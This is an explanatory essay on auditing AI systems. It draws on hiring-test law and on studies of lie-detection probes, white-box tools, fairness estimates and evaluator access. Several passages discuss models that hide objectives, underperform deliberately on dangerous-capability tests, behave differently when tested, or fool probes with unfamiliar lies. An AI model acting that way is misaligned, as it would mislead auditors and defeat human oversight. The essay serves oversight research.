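White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool, meant to push the model's internal activity toward honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

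Despite these results, a model's internals may still contain at least as much useful information as its replies. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored a helpful tool, could not tell its signal from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. A stronger agent or a human specialist might do better. Calling the best tool "black-box" also stretches the term, because the tool bypasses the chat format, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An auditor would have to ask the company for that access.

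Success also depended on how a model had acquired its behavior. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder training, but its advantage largely disappeared on conversation-trained models with the stricter training. A real auditor would not know which kind of model they had, so they could not tell how much reassurance to take from a failed search.

### Trading access for data and computing power

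In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor who is refused deeper access can make up for it with more queries or a more powerful analysis. They varied three resources:

- Access started with the system's output. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of a neural network's calculation. The researchers revealed these one at a time, starting nearest the output.
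- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts.
- Computing power meant the size of the "probe", a small neural network that did the auditor's job. They measured it by the number of parameters the probe could adjust.

For each combination, they trained a probe on examples with known answers and tested it on other examples, repeating this 64 times with different random choices. If two combinations do equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

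| Task | Systems audited | Data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' selection rates | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Detect a response swapped for another | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | Access to one hidden layer |

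(A classifier sorts cases into categories, here yes or no.)

The fairness gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates, so an employer that selects 60% of one group and 40% of another has a gap of 0.20. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense because the outputs already contain the selection decisions, and reading the hidden layers does not add applicants to the sample. If an auditor simply counts decisions and about half of each group passes, the estimated gap in pass rates has a standard error of 0.50 with two queries from each group, 0.10 with 50, and 0.02 with 1,250.

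In this experiment, though, the queries came from the same artificial population that the researchers used to calculate the true gap. An auditor who writes test résumés could measure the gap among those résumés precisely and still be wrong about the gap among the employer's real applicants.

### Detecting swapped responses

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. A value of 0.50 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every lie scores above every honest reply. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

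AUROC summarizes how well the probe ranks replies, but an auditor also has to choose a cutoff. If a probe caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies, then among 10,000 replies that included 100 lies, it would flag 90 lies and 495 honest replies. When lies are rare, most of the flagged replies can be false alarms even if the AUROC is high.

In the swapping task, a simulated developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. This substitute resembled the original input but received the opposite decision with similar confidence. With predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Averaged over the other settings, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these additions raised the average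 AUROC to only about 0.69. The first layer may help because it is closest to the input and so retains traces of what the classifier actually processed.

The swap was much easier to detect when the developer used the most similar input with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence. Such inputs were borderline cases with raw scores near zero, so access to the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection. Grey-box access may therefore expose only careless developers.

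The simulated developer also handed over the real internals for the wrong input. A developer who also falsified the internals would be harder to catch, though faking many layers consistently is more difficult than changing a yes to a no. The chance-level result, however, applies to a probe that judges each response on its own. An auditor with an employer's past decisions could resubmit the original applications and check whether the answers had changed.

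### Detecting familiar and unfamiliar lies

The lie-detection task used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each, a user asked a language model whether a simple statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the text of the instructions.

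The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. It was 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not fully replace access, but their results for individual language models are less uniform than these averages.

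| Language model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layer | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 |

The difference between the averages comes mostly from Qwen. Without Qwen, the averages would be 0.910 for more data and 0.905 for the hidden layer. For Mistral, extra transcripts helped more than the hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues warn that an access requirement based on one model may be wrong for another.

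With the most data and full access, the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on kinds that had not been in the training transcripts. In some of these new lies, the model denied knowing the answer to a question about a dangerous subject or deliberately chose a wrong answer. In others, it misdescribed its own character. For deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, the AUROC was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

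More access and more data sometimes lowered the probes' performance. On those wrong answers, probes without hidden layers did somewhat better, scoring 0.57 for Llama and 0.56 for Mistral. For probes with hidden layers, increasing the training transcripts from 100 to 3,000 slightly lowered average performance on unfamiliar lies.

When a model is instructed to lie, its hidden layers plausibly contain traces of the instructions, and the probe may have learned to recognize those traces instead of the lying. An auditor who knew only the 0.99 figure would trust the probe far too much, as an employer might put too much trust in a validation study done for a different kind of job.

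Training the probes also required replies the researchers had already labeled as lies or honest answers, and a company under audit is unlikely to supply 100 confirmed lies. Other methods might achieve more with the same access, so the reported accuracies are a minimum for what that access allows. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes, which is consistent with the small benefit from extra computing power.

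"Access" in this study also meant only reading outputs and intermediate values. The probes had no access to the models' training data, source code or internal test results, and the researchers did not alter the models' weights to see how their behavior changed. Goyal and colleagues leave testing access to weights and training data for future work. Such a test could compare auditors who had only the training data with auditors who had only the internals. Neither the 2025 game nor *AuditBench* made that comparison.

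### Estimating whether a fairer model exists

Some auditors cannot examine the disputed model at all. A rejected applicant could prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists by building one, but most applicants cannot get enough data and computing power to train a competitor to a commercial scoring model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed training small models and using them to estimate what a large one could achieve.

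They measure a model's accuracy by its loss, which is lower when the model gives high probabilities to what happened. Before averaging, an outcome the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one it gave 10% adds about 2.30. Plotting the lowest achievable loss for each possible fairness gap produces a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, another model could have a smaller gap without predicting any worse.

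The applicant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and of how much data the developer used to train it. The method then has four steps:

1. Train several small models, putting a different amount of weight on reducing the fairness gap in each.
2. Measure each model's loss and gap on the test data, and trace the best results.
3. Fit a formula to that curve, ideally with several model and dataset sizes.
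4. Put the disputed model's size and amount of training data into the formula to estimate the frontier for models of that scale.

The formula, after some rearrangement, is:

loss = C₁ + C₂ ÷ N^C₃ + C₂ ÷ D^C₄ + C₅ × P

P = C₆ × [u ÷ (2(1 − u)) − log(1 − u)] + (1 − C₆) × [(1 − u) ÷ (2u) − log(u)]

- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of training examples.
- u is C₇ minus the fairness gap. In the theory, C₇ is the favored group's average score, so u is the other group's average score.
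- C₁ to C₇ are constants that the applicant estimates from the small models.

The terms with N and D move the whole curve up or down, while P determines its shape. Researchers can therefore find the shape using small models, then use the N and D terms to estimate where the curve for a large model should lie.

With one set of the paper's constants, completely closing a gap of about 0.12 raises the loss by 0.05. Enlarging the model from 8,080 to 423,040 parameters lowers the loss by almost 0.10. A company that could afford the larger model could therefore close the gap and still predict better than the smaller model at its best. An employer with a large model, a gap of 0.12 and a small model's accuracy would have trouble arguing that no alternative existed.

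Cen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the formula gives an upper limit on the lowest achievable loss. One assumption is that the other features are unrelated to group membership. They then tested the formula on 10,000 artificial examples that violated this assumption, each with 20 features. They trained 300 models of each of four sizes, and the fitted curves followed the best results closely but not perfectly.

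The test is encouraging but doesn't fully match the promised use. The method has seven constants, so in principle seven small models are enough, but the researchers trained 1,200. They also found that several different sets of constants fitted well, and they chose at least one set when they could already see the larger models' results. The test is therefore good evidence that the formula can describe these curves, but weaker evidence that it can predict new ones.

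The experiment also used a fixed amount of training data, so it did not test the term with D. With the constants above, the calculated lowest loss for the largest model with a million training examples is about −0.11, but a loss can't be negative. An applicant whose opponent has far more data would have to train models on several amounts of data before relying on that term.

An employer could also dispute how the applicant draws the curve. Cen and colleagues call their method conservative because the best possible models can only be better than the ones an applicant finds. But they suggest that an applicant may draw the fitted curve below all the observed results, which makes the employer's model look further from the frontier and helps the applicant's case.

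If the training data record whom recruiters hired in the past, a low loss shows only that a model reproduces their decisions well. The gap in the formula compares average scores, so it can miss a disparity among the top scorers. New York City's median-based ratios can miss it too.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a court may require an actual alternative instead of an estimate that one exists. They suggest that the estimate could still support a new request for the model or training data after the judge has refused an earlier one.

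## What hiring-test law implies for access to features, training data and internals

A judge or regulator who receives a request for access to a model or its training data has to decide what the auditor needs. No court has settled this for a frontier model. The legal precedents concern hiring tests and the experiments cover a few kinds of audit, so applying either to a frontier model requires inference. It is sensible to start with the company's claim, because a claim about how often a system does something requires different evidence than a claim about what it could do.

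### What takes the place of a job analysis and a criterion

An employer validating a test studies the job and then picks a criterion, such as orders filled per hour, but a developer claiming that its model is safe has no job to study. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) suggests starting with the exact claim and asking how far it goes beyond the measurements. A high score on International Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence of human-level reasoning, an abstract construct that also includes common sense and adaptability. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs, so a test may support a narrow claim even if it cannot support a broad one.

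Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help with a dangerous task. Nobody can test the claim as worded, because the developer hasn't defined how much help is meaningful, and "help" could mean anything from answering one question to planning the whole project. A testable version would be that untrained people with the model are at most two percentage points more likely to succeed at the task than similar people with only a search engine.

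To write such a claim, the developer needs a threat analysis in place of the job analysis. Specialists would set out who might attempt the task, which steps stop most of them, what help they could get elsewhere, and how much extra success would matter. An auditor needs to read this analysis for the same reason the missing job analysis mattered at Albemarle. Without it, the developer might test the easy steps and skip the ones that stop most people.

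The natural criterion would be success at the dangerous task itself, but no responsible researcher can let people attempt it. Researchers can instead choose a harmless task that requires similar skills and give the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), random assignment shows whether access to the model caused a difference in results, but not whether the harmless task is a fair substitute for the dangerous one, or whether the result holds for other people or a later version of the model.

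The guidelines also distinguish the effect of receiving the model from the effect of using it. If using the model raises a person's success rate by ten points, but only half of the people who receive it use it, the average effect of receiving it is five points. The effect of using it matters more for a dangerous task, since a determined person would use the tool.

A trial that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. Suppose 10% of people succeed in each of two groups of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +12 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a model that doubles the success rate. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 1,700 people in each group. An auditor should therefore ask for the interval as well as the finding of no significant difference.

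Published tests of language models are often weak on these points. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review covered conference papers, so it is not evidence about companies' private tests.

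*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that companies present a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim, and that a designated assessor check whether the evidence supports it. The assessor should not average across areas in a way that lets strength in one hide a serious weakness in another. For the claim about the dangerous task, 1,000 correct refusals would not make up for a trial that tested the wrong skills.

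### Features and components

In *Teal*, the Supreme Court let workers challenge one test in a hiring process even though the process's final totals favored their group. The Guidelines call for a complete description of any procedure that researchers study. Both are precedents for letting an auditor examine the parts of a hiring system separately. For a résumé scorer, the auditor would need the list of features, an explanation of how the scorer combines them, and a record of which version produced each score.

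Cen and Alur use the term "skeleton" for something close to this, covering the model's type, its inputs and outputs, and the links between components, but not the weights. In their hiring example, software sorts each résumé into a job category, sends it to that category's algorithm for a score between 0 and 1, and applies a cutoff. An auditor who knew this could check whether the first step sends women to lower-paid categories, which comparing scores within each category would miss. But systems with identical skeletons can behave very differently, so the auditor also has to run the system.

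Extending *Teal* to a chatbot's safety filter is an inference, but an example shows why it is useful. Suppose the model alone would answer 10% of disguised dangerous requests and the filter alone would miss 5% of them. Together they let through 0.5% if their failures are unrelated, but 5% if every disguise that gets past the filter also works on the model. The combined rate does not show how much of the protection depends on the filter, which matters if the company's staff use the model without it or someone steals the weights.

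Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that, to establish the worst case, auditors need versions of a model without safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests the released model would refuse. At their second assurance level, auditors would also verify that the model they examine is the one the company deploys.

A company has good reason to restrict access to a model that has no safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. It suggests protections such as temporary accounts that switch off automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and records of what each evaluator did. The company could still object that the public never gets this version, so tests on it exaggerate the danger. That objection is good if the company's claim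 is only about the released product, but not if it claims that the model itself lacks the ability being tested.

### Training data

The workers in the Albemarle study differed from the job applicants in race, age and experience. Under section 14B(4) of the Guidelines, a study's sample should, as far as feasible, represent the candidates normally available for the job. This rule is about validation studies, but it can easily be extended to training data for a scorer like those of pymetrics, because the employees in the sample determined the scoring. An auditor would need to know how many people were in the sample, how the employer chose them, and why it counted them as high performers.

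The comparison with language models is less direct, and the main concern there is overlap between training data and test questions. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this overlap and keeping some questions unpublished. Their example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because their training data had included the original questions or close variants.

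Overlap between test and training data can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is. If the model memorized the answers to a quiz on a dangerous subject, its score overstates what it can work out. If its developers trained it to refuse the test's prompts, its refusal rate will overstate how often it refuses unfamiliar ones. Suppose that 120 of 200 test prompts were in the training data, and the model refuses all of those but only 40 of the other 80. The reported refusal rate is 80%, but the rate on unfamiliar prompts is 50%.

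An auditor needs to search the data to find overlap but does not need a copy. The company could keep the data on its own computers and let the auditor run searches under supervision. The auditor should also be able to draw random documents from the original files and check that the search finds them, because it covers only what the company indexed. Searches for exact wording will still miss paraphrases.

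An auditor who writes new questions and keeps them secret can avoid most of this, which is a strong argument against demanding training data. But new questions cannot show whether the company's earlier results were sound, or whether it removed hazardous documents before training, as it might claim. No experiment has isolated what training data adds to an audit. The case for access is therefore strongest when the auditor has a particular claim or test result to check. It is weaker when the auditor wants to search the data for general signs of danger, because the same data can produce models that behave differently.

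### Internals

Hiring law offers little precedent for giving auditors access to a neural network's internals. The Guidelines call for the weights that an employer gives to different parts of a test, which could fit on one page. *Detroit Edison* and *Kronos* were about test questions, scores and studies. Experiments offer better evidence. Goyal and colleagues found that hidden layers added little to estimates of a fairness gap but helped to detect swapped responses. This suggests that an auditor needs internals to check claims about things that outputs cannot reveal, but usually not to check claims about how often a system produces a certain output.

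An auditor can check whether a résumé scorer recommends men and women at similar rates by running it on a large enough set of real applications. Replies alone may not show whether a model has a hidden objective or deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that concealed either could give the same replies as one with nothing to conceal. Claims that a model lacks an ability are harder to check from replies than the scorer's recommendation rates, but easier than hidden objectives or deliberate underperformance. Prompts may fail to bring out an ability that a little further training would reveal.

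Auditors may not get an answer from internals either. The probes that detected familiar lies did much worse on unfamiliar ones, and the best tool in *AuditBench* did not use internals. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones. A company could fairly object to taking a security risk for such unreliable methods.

The access an auditor needs depends partly on the company's own evidence. If the company cites an analysis of internals to show that its model has no hidden objective, an auditor has to be able to repeat that analysis. If the company has no such evidence, the auditor can report that nobody has tested the claim in a way that could have refuted it.

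"De facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor analyze the weights but not copy them, would reduce the security risk.

### Study records

Access to study records has the firmest legal basis. The Guidelines call for reporting every relationship that researchers investigated, with uncorrected correlations, and the appeals court in *Kronos* refused to limit the EEOC to studies that the vendor had relied on. An equivalent file for an AI evaluation would include every run, even discarded ones, with the model version, prompts, number of attempts, scoring instructions and raw replies. Applying the rule to AI is a modest inference, because a developer can select favorable runs just as a consultant can select favorable correlations.

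If an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing one run of an unreliable test, it has an 83% chance of passing at least one of five independent runs. A developer could report only the passing run without saying anything false. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their second assurance level to catch this kind of selective reporting.

Auditors also need the unadjusted results. Suppose a model completes 12 of 40 dangerous-capability tasks, and the developer then excludes ten tasks as faulty, including eight that the model completed. The success rate falls from 30% to 13%. The exclusions may be justified, as corrections for range restriction sometimes are, but an auditor who sees only the 13% cannot judge them.

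Section 4D of the Guidelines lets agencies infer adverse impact when records are missing and the affected group is underrepresented. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite financial audit standards that work this way. When access is refused or logs are missing, an AI auditor can fairly infer that the company has not supported its claim, but not that its model is dangerous.

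The most serious objection to full disclosure is that a company that must reveal every bad result may run fewer tests or, like Workday, have its lawyers direct them. A regulator could limit this by specifying the required tests and records in advance, so that a missing result would be obvious. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends setting standards of evidence before testing where feasible. The company could still explore other questions privately, but outsiders might never learn what it found.

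### Terms of access

The EEOC could take Kronos to court for data, but auditors under Local Law 144 could only ask for it and sometimes did not get it. This difference is the best reason to give evaluators a right of access that does not depend on the company's consent. The precedent covers a public agency, so the nearest equivalent for AI would be a regulator that holds the right and appoints the evaluators.

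Detroit Edison's offer to show its tests to a psychologist is a precedent for using qualified intermediaries. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in company mergers. A "clean team" sees confidential material but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. They also propose legal liability for evaluators who leak, and test environments that prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests.

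Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. Few evaluators could use a right of access if they had to raise that money themselves, but taking it from the developer threatens their independence. A regulator could collect a fee from developers and pay the evaluators, although hiring law has no precedent for this.

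In *Kronos*, the court used a confidentiality order to protect trade secrets. By contrast, a California privacy law quoted by Cen and Alur lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their risk assessments. A similar clause in an AI auditing law could let a developer withhold its prompts, training data and internals.

A right of access also needs a timetable. The *Kronos* dispute lasted more than four years. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes. Brundage and colleagues recommend rapid, independent mediation when companies and auditors disagree about access.

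The best argument against requiring access by law is that companies have sometimes volunteered more than any hiring law required, as Anthropic did with METR. A statute would probably list specific materials, and companies might provide only those. But a company can decline to renew a voluntary arrangement after an evaluator finds something serious, which is when outsiders most need the evidence.

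### A claim of no meaningful help

For the developer's claim about the dangerous task, each kind of access would let an auditor reach a different conclusion.

| Access | What the auditor could conclude | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Published summary only | Whether the claim is specific enough to test | Whether the evidence is accurate or complete |
| Black-box, released product | How often the product answers the auditor's own requests | Whether the filter or the model prevents harmful answers |
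| Black-box, version without safeguards | How well the model performs on harmless substitute tasks when it does not refuse | Abilities that the auditor's prompts did not bring out |
| Grey-box | Whether the model gave correct answers a high probability even when it replied with something else | Whether people could make use of those answers |
| White-box | Whether further training reveals more ability | Forms of concealment that the auditor's tools do not detect |
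| Outside-the-box | Whether the trial covered the right steps, was large enough and included every run | Whether the results hold for real attempts |

Suppose the released product refuses 98% of the auditor's requests, the version without safeguards does well on the substitute tasks, and the company's trial finds no difference between two groups of 50 people. The auditor could support a claim that the product rarely answers requests of the kind tested, but not a claim that the model gives no meaningful help, because the trial was too small and the model did well without its safeguards.

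White-box access would add little here, since the simpler tests have already exposed the problem. It would help more if the version without safeguards had done badly, because it would then be unclear whether the model lacked the ability or the auditor's prompts had failed to bring it out.

Even every kind of access would leave some uncertainty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each credible interpretation of the evidence. Offering the model through a well-tested filter might be justified whether or not the model has a dangerous ability. Publishing its weights would be much harder to justify, because users could then run it without the filter.

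### Where the comparison with hiring tests is weakest

An employer validates a test for a particular job, but a general-purpose model has many uses. The Guidelines let an employer rely on another workplace's validation study if the work is substantially the same. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* similarly has the provider supply evidence of a system's capabilities and limits, while the organization that deploys the system justifies its local use. This division could work for a hospital that buys a scheduling tool. But when someone asks a public chatbot for help with a crime, no organization like the hospital has examined that use, so the developer has to anticipate it.

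The lack of outcome data is a bigger problem. An employer can see how its new workers perform, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes that have not happened. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. It dropped criterion validity because there is no accepted standard to check such tests against. None of the studies received a high rating for external validity, and responsible researchers may never achieve one for the most dangerous properties. The ratings are partly subjective and the studies cover models released by mid-2025, but testing newer models would not supply the missing standard.

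More testing helps only up to a point. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. Over ten million similar uses, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. An auditor can report the limit but should not call the model "validated" in the sense employers use for a typing test.

Models may also recognize when they are being tested, as job applicants do. Many applicants would claim to be always cheerful on a personality test, and a criterion-related study can expose such false answers by comparing them with the applicants' later work. When an auditor tests a model for a dangerous ability, the test may be the only evidence, so a model that behaves differently during tests could mislead the auditor completely. Logs of ordinary use, with personal details removed, are the closest substitute for later work records, though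 they may contain few or no examples of the rare behavior.

The Guidelines set no fixed lifetime for a validation study. Under Section 5K, it depends on the circumstances, including changes in the job and labor market. A frontier model may change every month. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases as they occur, and monitor a model's behavior continuously. But they acknowledge that experts have not agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Too low a threshold would subject the company to constant re-examination, while too high a threshold would leave findings that describe an outdated model.

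The danger of theft weakens the comparison with *Detroit Edison*. The utility could have replaced a leaked test, slowly and at some expense, but a thief who steals a model's weights can keep using them after the developer trains a new model. Even a trusted expert should therefore normally examine the weights at the developer's site. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could let an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in trials of the technology, but only on small systems outside production.

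The Guidelines required validation only after a procedure had an adverse impact. Waiting for measured harm makes little sense if the harm could be catastrophic or irreversible. Uuk and colleagues argue that weak evidence of such a risk is a reason to seek better evidence. Developers could reply that requiring access before any harm is measured would burden companies that have harmed nobody, which the Guidelines avoided doing to employers.

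*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* offers a way to limit that burden. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a larger advance or when the decision to release depends on the results. A regulator could instead require an audit only when a company publicly claims its model is safe, but companies could avoid it by saying nothing. A rule based on capability is harder to avoid, although an independent tester would first have to assess each new model to determine which level of access applied.
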